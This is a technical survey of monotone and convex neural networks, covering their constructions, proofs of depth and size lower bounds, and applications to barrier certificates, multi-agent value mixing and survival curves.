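The constant $\rho$ sets how strong the constraint is. On a bounded convex region, every polynomial is $\rho$-semiconvex for large enough $\rho$. These networks can therefore approximate every continuous function there if $\rho$ can grow with the target, but a larger $\rho$ guarantees less about the shape of the output.

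A function is *quasiconvex* if its value between two points never exceeds the larger of its values at those points:

$$f(\lambda x+(1-\lambda)y)\le\max\{f(x),f(y)\}\quad\text{for }0\le\lambda\le1.$$

A function $f$ is quasiconvex if the set where $f$ is at most $t$ is convex for every $t$. Every monotone function of one input is quasiconvex, including the ramp and $\sqrt x$.

Some quasiconvex functions have the form $\varphi(g(x))$, where $g$ is convex and $\varphi$ is non-decreasing. For instance, $\ln(1+x^2)$ is the increasing function $\ln(1+t)$ applied to $x^2$. Park and Kim approximate $g$ with an ICNN and $\varphi$ with a non-negative combination of ramps. If $\varphi$ and $g$ are smooth, the combined error in values and slopes is again at most $\varepsilon$ with about $\varepsilon^{-d}$ weights and biases.

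General quasiconvex functions need a different construction. A closed convex set is the intersection of half-spaces, so a plane can separate any point where $f$ exceeds $t$ from the set where $f$ is at most $t$. For each direction $a$, let $\varphi_a(s)$ be the smallest value of $f$ at points $y$ with $a\cdot y\ge s$. Then $\varphi_a$ is nondecreasing, and $\varphi_a(a\cdot x)\le f(x)$. The separating planes give directions $a$ for which $\varphi_a(a\cdot x)$ is close to $f(x)$. The network therefore takes the maximum of finitely many one-variable monotone networks, one for each direction.

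If $f$ changes by at most a constant times the distance between inputs, about $\varepsilon^{-d}$ directions are enough for a uniform error of $\varepsilon$. Each direction needs about $1/\varepsilon$ ramps, so the total number of ramps is of order $\varepsilon^{-(d+1)}$. This theorem gives no guarantee about the slopes.

Park and Kim tested all four designs against ordinary networks of similar size, with and without a penalty for violating the required shape. The table gives the combined error in values and slopes for the largest number of inputs in each test, averaged over three training runs.

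| Required shape | Inputs | Shape built in | Ordinary network | Ordinary network with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convex | 8 | 0.515 | 2.049 | 1.969 |
| Semiconvex | 8 | 0.509 | 0.452 | 0.454 |
| Quasiconvex | 16 | 0.193 | 0.192 | 0.184 |
| Non-decreasing function of a convex one | 32 | 0.112 | 0.269 | 0.251 |

The task partly explains the large advantage in the convex test. The networks had to solve a differential equation without seeing the solution's values inside the region, and convexity ruled out non-convex functions that might nearly satisfy the equation. In the semiconvex test, the networks learned from the exact solution, and the ordinary networks were slightly more accurate.

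The quasiconvex test also shows that random checks can easily miss violations. With 16 inputs, 12,000 random checks per run found no violation in the penalised networks, but a search that adjusted the points to maximise the violation found one equal to 36% of the typical range of the network's output. For networks without a penalty, the figure was about 100%.

### Convexity in some inputs only

A model may need to be convex in the inputs $x$ that someone will optimise, but not in the inputs $v$ that describe the conditions under which they do so. For example, $x^2+vx$ is convex in $x$ for every fixed $v$, but it is not convex in $x$ and $v$ jointly, because it equals $-x^2$ along the line $v=-2x$.

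Amos and colleagues handle this case by letting an ordinary network adjust the weights of an ICNN. The ordinary network starts from $u_0=v$ and computes hidden layers $u_1,u_2,\dots$ without sign constraints. The layers of the convex part are

$$z_{k+1}=\mathrm{ReLU}\bigl(W_k(z_k\circ[A_ku_k+p_k]_+)+U_k(x\circ(B_ku_k+q_k))+V_ku_k+b_k\bigr).$$

The symbol $\circ$ multiplies two lists entry by entry, and $[\cdot]_+$ replaces negative entries with 0. Only $W_k$ must be non-negative. Once $v$ is fixed, the expressions containing $u_k$ are constants. The first multiplies $z_k$ by non-negative numbers, and the second multiplies $x$ by numbers of either sign. The network is then an ICNN in $x$, so its output is convex in $x$. The term $vx$ in the example comes from the second product. The family includes every ICNN and, with suitable weights, every ordinary network in $v$ with the same number of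 layers.

### Learning a convex function for each connection

Kolmogorov–Arnold networks replace the weight on each connection with a learned function of one variable, and each unit adds up the results. Deschatre and Warin (2026), in *Input Convex Kolmogorov Arnold Networks*, make these networks convex with rules like those of ICNNs. Every one-variable function must be convex, and those after the first layer must also be non-decreasing.

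In the simpler of Deschatre and Warin's two designs, the one-variable functions are piecewise linear. The network learns a first slope and the changes in slope from piece to piece, and replaces negative changes with 0. In later layers, the first slope must also be non-negative. Later layers have no direct connections from the input, but on a bounded region the first layer can output both $x_i$ and $-x_i$, and later layers can pass them on. They proved that this design can approximate every convex function with bounded slopes on a cube. Their second design uses cubic curves, which give a smoother gradient, but it has no universality proof.

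They compared both designs with ICNNs on the convex target

$$\sum_{i=1}^d\bigl(|x_i|+|1-x_i|\bigr)+x^\top Ax,$$

where $A$ is a positive-definite matrix. With three inputs, the best ICNN they tried had a mean squared error of 0.000094 with 105,284 parameters. A piecewise linear network with 19,680 parameters had an error of 0.000114, which is within the variation between training runs. However, it took 0.54 seconds per hundred training steps, against 0.14 for the ICNN.

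With seven inputs, a version that also learns where each function changes slope was more accurate than the best ICNN and had far fewer parameters. The target function suits this design because the target's kinks all come from one-variable functions. The test therefore gives little information about convex functions whose kinks run in other directions.

### Convex networks that break the sign rule

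The sign rule guarantees convexity, but a network can be convex without obeying it. For example, $2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x)-\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$ has a negative output weight but is convex, because its slope increases from 1 to 2 at $x=0$. In *Convexity in ReLU Neural Networks*, Gagneux, Massias and colleagues (2025) asked whether networks that break the rule can compute convex functions that ICNNs of the same size cannot.

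Gagneux and colleagues proved that an ICNN can compute every convex function that an unconstrained network with one hidden layer computes, using the same number of hidden units. Where only one unit switches on or off, the slope changes in proportion to that unit's output weight, so the weight must be non-negative if the function is convex. A negative weight can occur only if another unit switches at the same place and outweighs it, and the two can then be merged. In the example, the function equals $x+\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$, which satisfies the sign constraint and needs one unit fewer.

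With two hidden layers the answer changes. Their counterexample has two units in each layer. Writing $p=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1)$ and $q=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)$, it is

$$f(x)=\mathrm{ReLU}(-p+q-1)+\mathrm{ReLU}(2p+q-0.5).$$

The weight −1 on $p$ breaks the sign rule. But the first of these two units is active only when $q>1+p$, and then the second is active too. Together they contribute $p+2q-1.5$, in which the weight on $p$ is positive. The whole function is

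$$f(x)=\max(0,\;2p+q-0.5,\;p+2q-1.5),$$

which is convex because $p$ and $q$ are convex and have non-negative weights.

Gagneux and colleagues proved that no ICNN with two hidden layers of two units each can compute $f$, even with direct connections. But $f$ has six affine pieces, so the chain of running maxima computes it with five hidden layers of one unit each. The sign rule therefore excludes no convex function that ReLU networks can compute, though it can require a different architecture.

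Without the sign rule, one needs another way to establish that a trained network is convex. Gagneux and colleagues showed that a finite number of tests is enough. For each pair of neighbouring regions on which the network is affine, it is enough to take one point $x$ in the first and one point $y$ in the second, with the segment between them crossing the shared boundary, and check that

$$(\nabla f(x)-\nabla f(y))\cdot(x-y)\ge0.$$

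One pair of points per boundary is enough because the gradient is constant within each region. If the condition holds at every boundary, the function is convex everywhere.

In the counterexample, the points (0.1, 2) and (−0.1, 2) lie on opposite sides of the boundary $x_1=0$. The gradients there are (1, 2) and (0, 2), and the product is 0.2, so this boundary meets the criterion. If the weight 2 on $p$ were 0.5, the first gradient would be (−0.5, 2) and the product −0.1, so the network would not be convex. Gagneux and colleagues used this criterion to build an exact numerical check for small networks, including ones with many affine regions.

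## What the constraints cost in depth and number of units

ICNNs can compute every convex function that unrestricted ReLU networks can, but they may need many more hidden layers. In October 2026, Brunck and colleagues proved that unrestricted ReLU networks with two hidden layers and enough units can compute every continuous piecewise linear function exactly, over the whole input space. One hidden layer is not enough, because it cannot compute the maximum of three numbers.

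### The conjecture about maxima

Work on exact depth focuses on the maximum of $n$ numbers because every other case reduces to it. Wang and Sun showed in 2005 that every continuous piecewise linear function of $d$ inputs can be written by adding and subtracting maxima of $d+1$ affine functions. The ramp, for example, is $\max(0,x)-\max(0,x-1)$. An unrestricted network can compute all these maxima in parallel and combine them in the output layer.

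The obvious way to compute the maximum of $n$ numbers is to compare them in pairs, keep the larger of each pair, and repeat. Each round uses one hidden layer, so this takes $\lceil\log_2n\rceil$ hidden layers, or three for five to eight numbers. Hertrich, Basu, Di Summa and Skutella conjectured that no ReLU network can compute the maximum with fewer. In 2025, Hertrich and four others refuted the conjecture by computing the maximum of five numbers with two hidden layers.

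Researchers then used computers to handle larger cases. In July 2026, *Shallower ReLU Network Representations via Exact Linear Algebra* gave networks with two hidden layers for the maximum of up to twelve numbers, found by solving large systems of linear equations exactly. Wang and Basu (2026), in *Representing MAX functions using two-hidden-layer ReLU networks*, found such networks for five to eight numbers with their own computer search. In August, Wang and Basu still described the question of whether some fixed number of hidden layers is enough for all $n$ as completely open. Brunck and colleagues settled it two months later.

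### Building a triangle

The proofs about depth, with and without sign constraints, translate functions into shapes. Take a maximum of linear functions,

$$F(x)=\max(v_1\cdot x,\dots,v_m\cdot x),$$

and let $P$ be the convex hull of the points $v_1,\dots,v_m$, which is the smallest convex set that contains them. $P$ determines $F$, because $F(x)$ is the largest value of $p\cdot x$ for any point $p$ in $P$. A single linear function $v\cdot x$ corresponds to the single point $v$.

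As in the earlier pyramid example, adding functions adds their shapes point by point, and applying ReLU joins the shape to the origin. These two operations build the triangle for $\max(0,x_1,x_2)$ as follows.

| Step | Function | Shape |
|---|---|---|
| Start | $x_1-x_2$ | the point (1, −1) |
| Apply ReLU | $\max(0,x_1-x_2)$ | the segment from (0, 0) to (1, −1) |
| Add $x_2$ | $\max(x_1,x_2)$ | the segment from (0, 1) to (1, 0) |
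| Apply ReLU | $\max(0,x_1,x_2)$ | the triangle with corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1) |

The two ReLU steps are two hidden layers. An ICNN with one hidden layer can only add up segments and shift the result. For example, $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1)+\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)$ gives the unit square. In any polygon that is a sum of segments, each side has a parallel side of the same length opposite it. A triangle has no parallel sides, so one hidden layer cannot produce it.

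An ICNN may start from any point. A non-negative ReLU network may start only from points without negative coordinates, which excludes (1, −1).

### How subtraction replaces depth

Unrestricted networks can also subtract, so they can build a shape by cutting up a larger one. When a plane cuts a solid into two parts, the functions of the two parts add up to the function of the whole solid plus the function of the cut surface. Any one of these four functions is thus a signed sum of the other three.

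Take the triangular prism with corners (0, 0, 0), (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) at the bottom and the corresponding three points one unit higher at the top. The plane through (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1) cuts it into a tetrahedron and a pyramid with a four-sided base. The prism is the sum of a triangle and a segment, so the rule gives

$$\max(0,x_1,x_2,x_3)=\max(0,x_1,x_2)+\max(0,x_3)+\max(x_1,x_2,x_3)-\max\bigl(x_3,\;\max(x_1,x_2)+\max(0,x_3)\bigr).$$

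At (2, 1, 3) this is 2 + 3 + 3 − 5 = 3. The subtracted term belongs to the pyramid, whose inner maxima fit into the first hidden layer and whose outer maximum fits into the second.

The tetrahedron needs only two hidden layers because pairwise comparisons find the maximum of four numbers in two rounds. But a pyramid of this kind needs only two hidden layers in any number of dimensions, as long as its base is a sum of segments in independent directions, like a slanted box. Brunck and colleagues call such pyramids *paramids*. They show that the shape corresponding to the maximum of $n$ numbers is a signed combination of paramids and lower-dimensional shapes. Those lower-dimensional shapes correspond to maxima of fewer numbers, which the network can already compute by induction.

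They give two proofs, one with tools from algebraic topology and one by direct counting. For three numbers, the counting proof starts from a triangle with sides of length 3. The three lines through its centre parallel to its sides cut it into three triangles with sides of length 1 and three parallelograms. The parallelograms are sums of segments, so they count as lower-dimensional. In general, the method enlarges the shape by a factor of $n$ and cuts it into $n$ copies of the original shape plus lower-dimensional terms. A signed sum of paramids equals $(n-1)!$ times these copies, so dividing by $n!$ gives the original shape. Claude Opus 5.5, a language model, helped to develop the counting proof and formalised it in the proof checker Lean.

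The division is necessary, because Haase, Hertrich and Loho had proved that networks with only whole-number weights need the tournament's $\lceil\log_2n\rceil$ hidden layers. *Shallower ReLU Network Representations via Exact Linear Algebra* points out that two hidden layers are also too few for ten to twelve numbers if every weight has a finite decimal expansion. Every floating-point number has such an expansion, so an ordinary computer cannot store a two-layer network for these cases without rounding some of its weights.

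Known constructions with two hidden layers also need very many units. Zimmermann (2026), in *Two Hidden Layers Suffice*, simplified the construction into the *caterpillar net*. For $N$ numbers, it has $N(N-1)/2+N+1$ units in the first hidden layer and $2^{O(N\log N)}$ in the second. Applying the recursion of Brunck and colleagues directly would take on the order of $2^{N^2}$ units. For five numbers, the caterpillar net has 16 units in the first layer and 9,702 in the second. For ten numbers, it has 56 and about 1.25 trillion, whereas a tournament uses 31 ReLU units in four hidden layers.

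Zimmermann does not show that two hidden layers require so many units. Approximation takes far fewer. Bakaev and colleagues cite a 2024 result of Safran, Reichman and Valiant that two hidden layers with on the order of $n^2$ units can approximate the maximum of $n$ numbers.

### Why an ICNN needs n − 1 hidden layers for a maximum

An ICNN cannot compute a maximum by a tournament of pairwise comparisons, because comparing two hidden values with ReLU requires subtracting one from the other, which the sign rule forbids. It can compare a running maximum with one new input at a time, and the chain in the previous section does this with $n-1$ hidden layers. Bakaev and colleagues proved that no ICNN can compute the maximum of $n$ numbers with fewer hidden layers, whatever their width.

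The proof works backward from the final shape. The maximum of $n$ numbers corresponds to a *simplex* of dimension $n-1$, which is a segment for two numbers, a triangle for three and a tetrahedron for four. As with the earlier pyramid, addition cannot produce a simplex from simpler shapes, so at some step the network must have joined a point to a shape $Q$ that it had built with fewer hidden layers.

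The face of the simplex opposite that point is a simplex of one dimension less, and it is also a face of $Q$. The face of a sum in a given direction is the sum of the faces of its parts, and joining a point to a shape either leaves the face unchanged, joins the point to it or replaces it with the point. So if we keep only the face in the direction of the smaller simplex at every step in the construction of $Q$, we get a valid construction of that simplex with at least one hidden layer fewer than the original network. Repeating the argument takes us from a tetrahedron to a triangle, a segment and finally a point, which needs no hidden layer. The network therefore needs at least one hidden layer for each dimension of the simplex.

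The extra depth comes from combining the sign rule with ReLU. Bakaev and colleagues note that, by a result of Valerdi, networks that obey the sign rule need depth only of order $\log n$ if each unit outputs the larger of two weighted sums, as in Gammer's networks. For ten numbers, the exact constructions compare as follows.

| Network | Hidden layers | Units |
|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted ReLU, tournament | 4 | 31 |
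| Unrestricted ReLU, caterpillar net | 2 | about 1.25 trillion |
| ICNN with ReLU, running maxima | 9 | 9 |
| ICNN with units that output the larger of two sums | 4 | 9 |

The ICNN with ReLU is the deepest of the four networks, but none of the others has fewer units. Its direct connections from the input replace the units that the unrestricted networks use to carry numbers forward.

The theorem of Bakaev and colleagues is about exact computation and gives no minimum error for shallower ICNNs, whereas the inequality in the previous section gives one for networks with one hidden layer.

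### A nested function for non-negative networks

Non-negative ReLU networks cannot even approximate the maximum of two numbers. To measure what depth is worth to them, Bakaev and colleagues use a function that they can compute. It starts from $m_0=0$ and repeats one step:

$$m_n(x)=\mathrm{ReLU}\bigl(x_n+m_{n-1}(x_1,\dots,x_{n-1})\bigr).$$

Let $x_k$ be the goods delivered to a warehouse on day $k$ minus the goods customers order that day. If the warehouse starts empty and drops any part of an order it cannot fill, $m_n$ is its stock after day $n$. With inputs 5, −7 and 2, the stock is 5, then 0, then 2.

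The formula is itself a non-negative network with $n$ hidden layers of one unit each, provided that each $x_k$ can enter layer $k$ directly. Bakaev and colleagues proved that no non-negative ReLU network with fewer hidden layers computes $m_n$, at any width and even with direct connections. Written out,

$$m_3(x)=\max(0,\;x_3,\;x_2+x_3,\;x_1+x_2+x_3),$$

so its shape has the corners (0, 0, 0), (0, 0, 1), (0, 1, 1) and (1, 1, 1). This is a tetrahedron, and its face opposite the origin is a shifted copy of the triangle that belongs to $m_2$. The argument about faces therefore applies again and removes one hidden layer at a time.

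An unrestricted network computes $m_n$ exactly with two hidden layers. An ICNN needs $n$ hidden layers, as many as a non-negative network, because replacing the inputs by the sums $y_k=x_k+\dots+x_n$ turns $m_n$ into $\max(0,y_1,\dots,y_n)$, which an ICNN cannot compute with fewer.

### An unlimited gap with three inputs

In these examples the required depth grows with the number of inputs, but three inputs are enough to make the gap in depth between ICNNs and unrestricted networks arbitrarily large. For every $k$, Bakaev and colleagues found a convex function of three inputs that no ICNN with $k$ hidden layers can compute. An unrestricted network can compute it with two hidden layers and on the order of $k^2$ units. Valerdi had already found such functions of four inputs.

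The solid corresponding to this function has a large patch of triangles on its surface, arranged in a triangular grid of radius $r$. If such a solid is a sum, one of the parts must contain a scaled copy of the whole patch, so addition does not help create it. Joining a point to a solid can create only triangles with a corner at that point. Each step back through a hidden layer therefore removes one corner of the patch together with its neighbours.

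If removing corners splits the patch into separate pieces, different parts of the network can process those pieces in parallel. But a cut that leaves two large pieces must run across the patch and remove on the order of $r$ corners. The network therefore needs on the order of $r$ hidden layers for a solid with about $r^2$ corners.

By contrast, two hidden layers are always enough for an ICNN to represent a convex function of two inputs that satisfies $F(\lambda x)=\lambda F(x)$ for all $\lambda\ge0$. This is because the shapes corresponding to these functions are polygons, and every polygon is a sum of segments and triangles.

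### An exponential gap in the number of units

Sign constraints can also increase the number of units required even when the network only has to approximate the function. Mikulincer and Reichman constructed monotone functions on the unit cube $[0,1]^d$ that unrestricted threshold networks can approximate to any fixed tolerance with a number of units polynomial in $d$. Non-negative threshold networks need at least $e^{d^\alpha}$ units, for some constant $\alpha>0$, to approximate the same functions with any uniform error below ½.

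The gap comes from Boolean circuits. A *monotone circuit* has AND and OR gates but no NOT gates. In 1985 Razborov studied circuits that decide whether a graph has a *perfect matching*, a way to pair up all its vertices along edges. Adding an edge never destroys a perfect matching, so the answer is a monotone function of the edges. Circuits with NOT gates can compute it with polynomially many gates, but Razborov proved that monotone circuits need a number of gates that grows faster than any polynomial.

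Tardos widened the gap to an exponential one in 1988, building on work by Razborov and by Alon and Boppana. The function Tardos used assigns each graph a whole number that is at least the size of the largest set of vertices that are all joined to one another, and at most the number of colours needed to give the two ends of every edge different colours.

Mikulincer and Reichman extend this function from lists of bits to the whole cube. They treat each input $x_i$ as the probability that bit $i$ equals 1, independently of the other bits, and take the expected value of the function. For OR this gives $x_1+x_2-x_1x_2$. The extension is monotone because its slope in $x_i$ is the average change in the original function when bit $i$ goes from 0 to 1.

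Suppose a non-negative threshold network approximates the extension with an error below ½. At the corners of the cube, rounding its output to the nearest whole number gives Tardos's function exactly. On these inputs, each unit checks whether a sum of bits with non-negative weights reaches some level. Beimel and Weinreb showed that a monotone circuit of polynomial size can perform this check. Replacing every unit with such a circuit gives a monotone circuit whose size is polynomial in the size of the network. Since this circuit must have exponentially many gates, the network must have exponentially many units.

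An unrestricted network can estimate the expected value by sampling. It rounds each input to a few binary digits, uses random bits to draw $r$ corners of the cube with the right probabilities, and averages the function over them. If the function's values lie between 0 and $M$, the average is off by more than $\delta$ with probability at most

$$2e^{-2r\delta^2/M^2}.$$

There are only finitely many rounded inputs. If $r$ is a large enough polynomial in $d$, their failure probabilities add up to less than 1. Some fixed choice of the random bits therefore works for every input, and one can build it into the network.

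This result is for uniform error and threshold units. Mikulincer and Reichman leave open whether the gap also exists for average squared error or for sigmoid units.

### Fitting n points

A smaller gap appears when a network has to fit data exactly. The construction of Mikulincer and Reichman described earlier fits $n$ monotone data points in $d$ dimensions with $(d+2)n$ units, and they show that the dependence on $n$ is unavoidable. Take $n$ points, each at least as large as the one before in every coordinate, with strictly increasing target values. If the weights are non-negative, a threshold unit in the first hidden layer that switches on at one point stays on at all later points. At least one such unit must switch on between each point and the next, because otherwise the network would give both points the same output.

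Mikulincer and Reichman state that the first hidden layer needs at least $n$ units, but they prove only that it needs at least $n-1$. For example, the single unit $H(x-1)$ fits the values 0 at $x=0$ and 1 at $x=1$. The same bound holds for an approximate fit if its error is less than half the smallest difference between successive values, since all the outputs must still differ.

Unrestricted threshold networks can fit $n$ points with on the order of $\sqrt n$ units, plus a number that depends only on how close together the points are. One advantage is that their units can switch more than once along a sequence of points. For example, the unit $H(x_2-x_1-\tfrac12)$ outputs 0, 1, 0, 1 and 0 at the points (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1), (1, 2) and (2, 2). If the points lie on a straight line, every threshold unit switches at most once along it, so even unrestricted networks need $n-1$ units in the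 first hidden layer.

### Convex networks as linear programmes

For convex networks, exponential lower bounds come from linear programming, the problem of optimising a linear function subject to linear inequalities. Hertrich and Loho (2024), in *Neural Networks and (Virtual) Extended Formulations*, consider *maxout* networks, whose units output the largest of several weighted sums. Maxout networks with two sums per unit include all bias-free ReLU networks, because a ReLU unit outputs the larger of its weighted sum and 0.

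An ICNN of this kind is a linear programme in disguise. For $\max(0,x_1,x_2)$, introduce a variable $y$ for the hidden unit and $t$ for the output, with the conditions

$$y\ge0,\quad y\ge x_1-x_2,\quad t\ge0,\quad t\ge y+x_2.$$

The smallest possible $t$ is the network's output. A network with $s$ units gives $2s$ inequalities. The translation relies on the sign rule because, if $y$ had a negative weight in the last condition, making $y$ larger than the unit's true output would let $t$ fall below the network's output.

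Hertrich and Loho apply this to the *maximum-weight matching* problem. Given a weight for every edge between $n$ vertices, the task is to choose edges that share no vertices and have the largest total weight. With four vertices and non-negative weights, the answer is

$$\max(w_{12}+w_{34},\;w_{13}+w_{24},\;w_{14}+w_{23}).$$

This function is convex in the weights for any number $n$ of vertices. Rothvoß proved that every linear programme that describes the possible matchings needs at least $2^{\Omega(n)}$ inequalities. Since a small ICNN would yield a small linear programme, every ICNN and every non-negative maxout network that computes the function exactly has at least $2^{\Omega(n)}$ units. The same bound holds for the length of the longest round trip through $n$ cities.

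Hertrich and Loho also prove a lower bound for approximation. If the output is between the true value and $1+\varepsilon$ times the true value whenever the weights are non-negative, the network needs at least $2^{\Omega(\min(n,1/\varepsilon))}$ units. For a fixed relative error such as 10%, this bound stops growing as $n$ increases, so it does not rule out small networks with moderate accuracy.

These bounds apply only to the constrained networks. Edmonds's 1965 algorithm solves the matching problem in polynomial time, but the paper gives no unrestricted polynomial-size network that computes the same function for real-valued weights. The result is therefore a weaker comparison than Mikulincer and Reichman's, which bounds both kinds of network.

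If a small unrestricted network for matching does exist, a single subtraction accounts for the whole difference. Hertrich and Loho prove that every unrestricted maxout network equals the difference of two non-negative ones, each with the same number of units as the original. The identity

$$\max(a-b,\,c)=\max(a,\,b+c)-b$$

moves a subtraction from the input of a unit to its output, and repeating this pushes all subtractions to the end of the network.

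## What monotone and convex networks are used for

Engineers accept the extra depth and units these networks need when their use of the model's output is valid only if the model is monotone or convex. For example, a safety proof may depend on monotonicity, and an optimisation routine may find the best plan only if the model is convex.

### Safety certificates for monotone systems

To show that a road network never becomes congested, one needs an argument that covers infinitely many states and all future times. A *barrier certificate* is a function $B$ of the system's state that is low for initial states, high for unsafe ones, and cannot go from low to high in one step. For some numbers $\gamma\le\delta<\eta$, it satisfies $B\le\gamma$ on all initial states, $B\ge\eta$ on all unsafe states, and

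$$B(x)\le\delta\quad\Rightarrow\quad B(f(x,u))\le\delta,$$

where $f(x,u)$ is the next state after $x$ under a disturbance $u$.

Alavi and colleagues consider systems in which $f$ is monotone and an unsafe state stays unsafe when any coordinate rises. They prove that such a system is safe exactly when it has a *monotone* barrier certificate, so it is enough to search among monotone functions. For a safe system, one such certificate $B$ is low on the set of states at or below some reachable state, and high elsewhere. Raising a state's coordinates can take it out of this set but never into it, so $B$ is monotone. If the set contained an unsafe state, a reachable state at or above it would also be unsafe, which is impossible in a safe system. A step of the system never leaves the set, because $f$ preserves order.

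Monotonicity also reduces the proof to finitely many simulator runs. The state space is divided into boxes. For each box with $B\le\delta$ at its lowest corner, it is enough to run the simulator one step from the highest corner, under the largest disturbance, and check that $B\le\delta$ at the resulting state. This covers every state $x$ in the box. If $B(x)\le\delta$, then $B\le\delta$ at the lowest corner too, so the box was checked. The state after $x$ is no higher than the state after the highest corner, so $B\le\delta$ there as well.

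For example, let $x_{t+1}=x_t/2+u$ with $u$ between 0 and 0.2. The system starts in [0, 0.4], and states from 0.8 to 1 are unsafe. With $B(x)=x$, $\gamma=0.4$, $\delta=0.7$ and $\eta=0.8$, the boxes [0, 0.4], [0.4, 0.8] and [0.8, 1] are enough. One step takes 0.4 to at most 0.4 and 0.8 to at most 0.6, both below 0.7. The last box needs no check because $B$ exceeds 0.7 throughout it.

Alavi and colleagues train a monotone network to serve as $B$, with a loss that adds up the violations at the corners. A loss of zero proves that the system is safe. Their *Max-Monotone Network* takes the minimum of several branches. All but one of the branches compute the maximum of some affine functions with non-negative weights and feed it into a non-negative network with one input. The remaining branch uses the largest coordinate of the state as that input.

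The largest system tested had 13,659 states and was a network of coupled oscillators with the layout of a power grid. Training found a controller and a certificate in 787 seconds with 13,666 simulator queries. Two earlier methods that do not use monotonicity failed on this system, and neither finished within 12 hours on a population model once it had three states. In two other tests, neither ordinary non-negative networks nor min-max networks of about the same size found a certificate within 12 hours.

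The benchmarks favour the new design, however, because each defines a state as unsafe when any coordinate exceeds a limit shared by all coordinates. Whether a state is unsafe therefore depends only on its largest coordinate, which one branch receives directly. The number of queries can also grow quickly. A traffic example with two states needed 103,000 boxes with a lookahead of one step. A longer lookahead allows coarser boxes, and the certificate for a traffic network with 1,000 states used a lookahead of 50,000 steps.

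The method does not apply directly if a rise in one quantity lowers another, though such a system can be embedded in a larger monotone one. It also cannot handle a requirement that a room be neither too hot nor too cold, because raising the temperature can make an unsafe state safe. The user must know in advance that the simulator is monotone.

Gauffriau and colleagues used a similar argument to replace a slow aircraft simulation $f$ with a monotone network $N$ that never underestimates it. They require $N$ at the lowest corner of each box to be at least $f$ at the highest corner. For any $x$ in the box,

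$$N(x)\ge N(\text{lowest corner})\ge f(\text{highest corner})\ge f(x).$$

The guarantee raised the root mean squared error to 309, from 3.3 for a network trained without it. The network without the guarantee underestimated 35% of the test points. Most of the added error came from the coarse boxes, since $f$ differed by 263 on average between the two corners. Finer boxes would reduce this difference, but with six inputs, halving the sides of the boxes requires 64 times as many.

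### Agents that choose their actions separately

In cooperative reinforcement learning, several agents share one reward. Ten agents with five actions each have about 9.8 million possible joint actions. In *QMIX* (2018), each agent has a network that rates its own actions, and a single *mixing network* combines the agents' ratings into a value for the joint action. The mixing weights are non-negative, so the joint value never falls when one agent's rating rises. The agents can therefore maximize the joint value by each picking their highest-rated action, which takes 50 ratings in total and no communication.

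In QMIX, separate networks generate the mixing weights from the state of the whole game, which only has to be known during training (*Weighted QMIX*, 2020). On combat tasks in the computer game StarCraft II, QMIX outperformed earlier methods that learn values for actions.

The original paper states that the mixing network can approximate any monotone function arbitrarily closely, and *Monotonic Value Function Factorisation for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2020) adds that this holds in the limit of infinite width. The claim is wrong for the usual mixing network, which has one hidden layer and so cannot closely approximate $\min(x_1,x_2)$ at any width.

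The usual activation, ELU, restricts the network further because it is convex and non-decreasing. Suppose a team earns 1 if at least one of two agents presses a button, and 0 otherwise. This reward is the OR function, so by the corner inequality at least one joint value is wrong by ¼ or more. The agents can still choose correctly, but training uses these values to estimate the values of earlier states.

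A mixing network would fail in some games even if it could compute every monotone function. Monotone mixing forces each agent to rank its own actions in the same order whatever the others do. *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that QMIX may therefore be unable to approximate the true joint values accurately. In the standard example, two agents each choose one action and receive the following shared payoff.

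| | Agent 2: A | Agent 2: B | Agent 2: C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1: A** | 8 | −12 | −12 |
| **Agent 1: B** | −12 | 0 | 0 |
| **Agent 1: C** | −12 | 0 | 0 |

Agent 1 should prefer A to B if agent 2 plays A, and B to A if agent 2 plays B, so no fixed ranking of its actions is right in both cases. Suppose the training data contain all nine pairs equally often. If both agents rank A highest, the best monotone fit gives 8 to the pair (A, A) and −6 to every other pair, with a mean squared error of 32. If both rank A lowest, the best fit gives 0 to the four pairs without A and −8 to the other five, with an error of 35.6.

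The correct ranking fits slightly better, but training may not find it. Against a partner who chooses at random, A earns −5.3 on average and B earns −4, so an untrained agent first learns to avoid A. Son and colleagues, who introduced this game in 2019, found that QMIX settled close to the values −8 and 0.

The data become more misleading once the agents avoid A. If each agent plays A only 10% of the time, ranking A highest gives a mean squared error of at least 21.2, while ranking it lowest gives 3.8. Agents that follow the best fit would then choose the wrong actions.

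Weighted QMIX counts errors on good joint actions more heavily. If (A, A) has weight 1 and every other pair has weight 0.1, the total weighted error over the nine pairs is 28.8 when A ranks highest and about 116 when it ranks lowest. The method identifies the good actions by also training a network without the monotonicity constraint.

QTRAN (2019) and QPLEX (2020) drop monotone mixing and require only that the agents' separate best choices form the best joint action. QPLEX starts from the value of the best joint action and subtracts penalties that can depend on what all the agents do. In this game it can start from 8, subtract 20 if one agent deviates from A, and subtract only 8 if both do.

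### Survival curves and distribution functions

Let $F(t,x)$ be the probability that a patient with features $x$ dies within time $t$ of an operation. This probability must not decrease in $t$, because otherwise the probability of dying during some period would be negative, but it may depend on $x$ in any way. A standard solution is to set $F=\sigma(N(t,x))$, where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid and $N$ is a network that is monotone in $t$ only. The survival curve is $1-F$.

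Monotonicity also allows training by maximum likelihood. A patient who died at time $t$ contributes $\ln(\partial F/\partial t)$ to the log-likelihood, and a patient who was still alive at the last check-up contributes $\ln(1-F)$. An ordinary network could have a negative slope in $t$, and the first logarithm would then be undefined. In 2022, Rindt and colleagues trained a monotone network this way and reported log-likelihoods as good as or better than those of earlier neural methods on several data sets, with predictions 20 to 100 times faster.

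With ReLU activations and non-negative weights, $N$ is convex in $t$, so it cannot fit some distributions of survival times. If 10% of patients die within one month of an operation, 15% within two and 17% within three, $N$ must equal −2.20, −1.73 and −1.59 at those times. The middle value is above the average of the other two, so no convex $N$ can match all three. A ReLU network can also be flat in $t$ over some interval. The density there is zero, so the penalty is infinite if a patient dies during that interval.

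Networks of sigmoid or tanh units avoid both problems, but they level off as $t$ grows, so $F$ approaches a limit below 1 and the model gives every patient a positive probability of never dying. Adding a term $ct$ with $c>0$ to $N$ corrects this.

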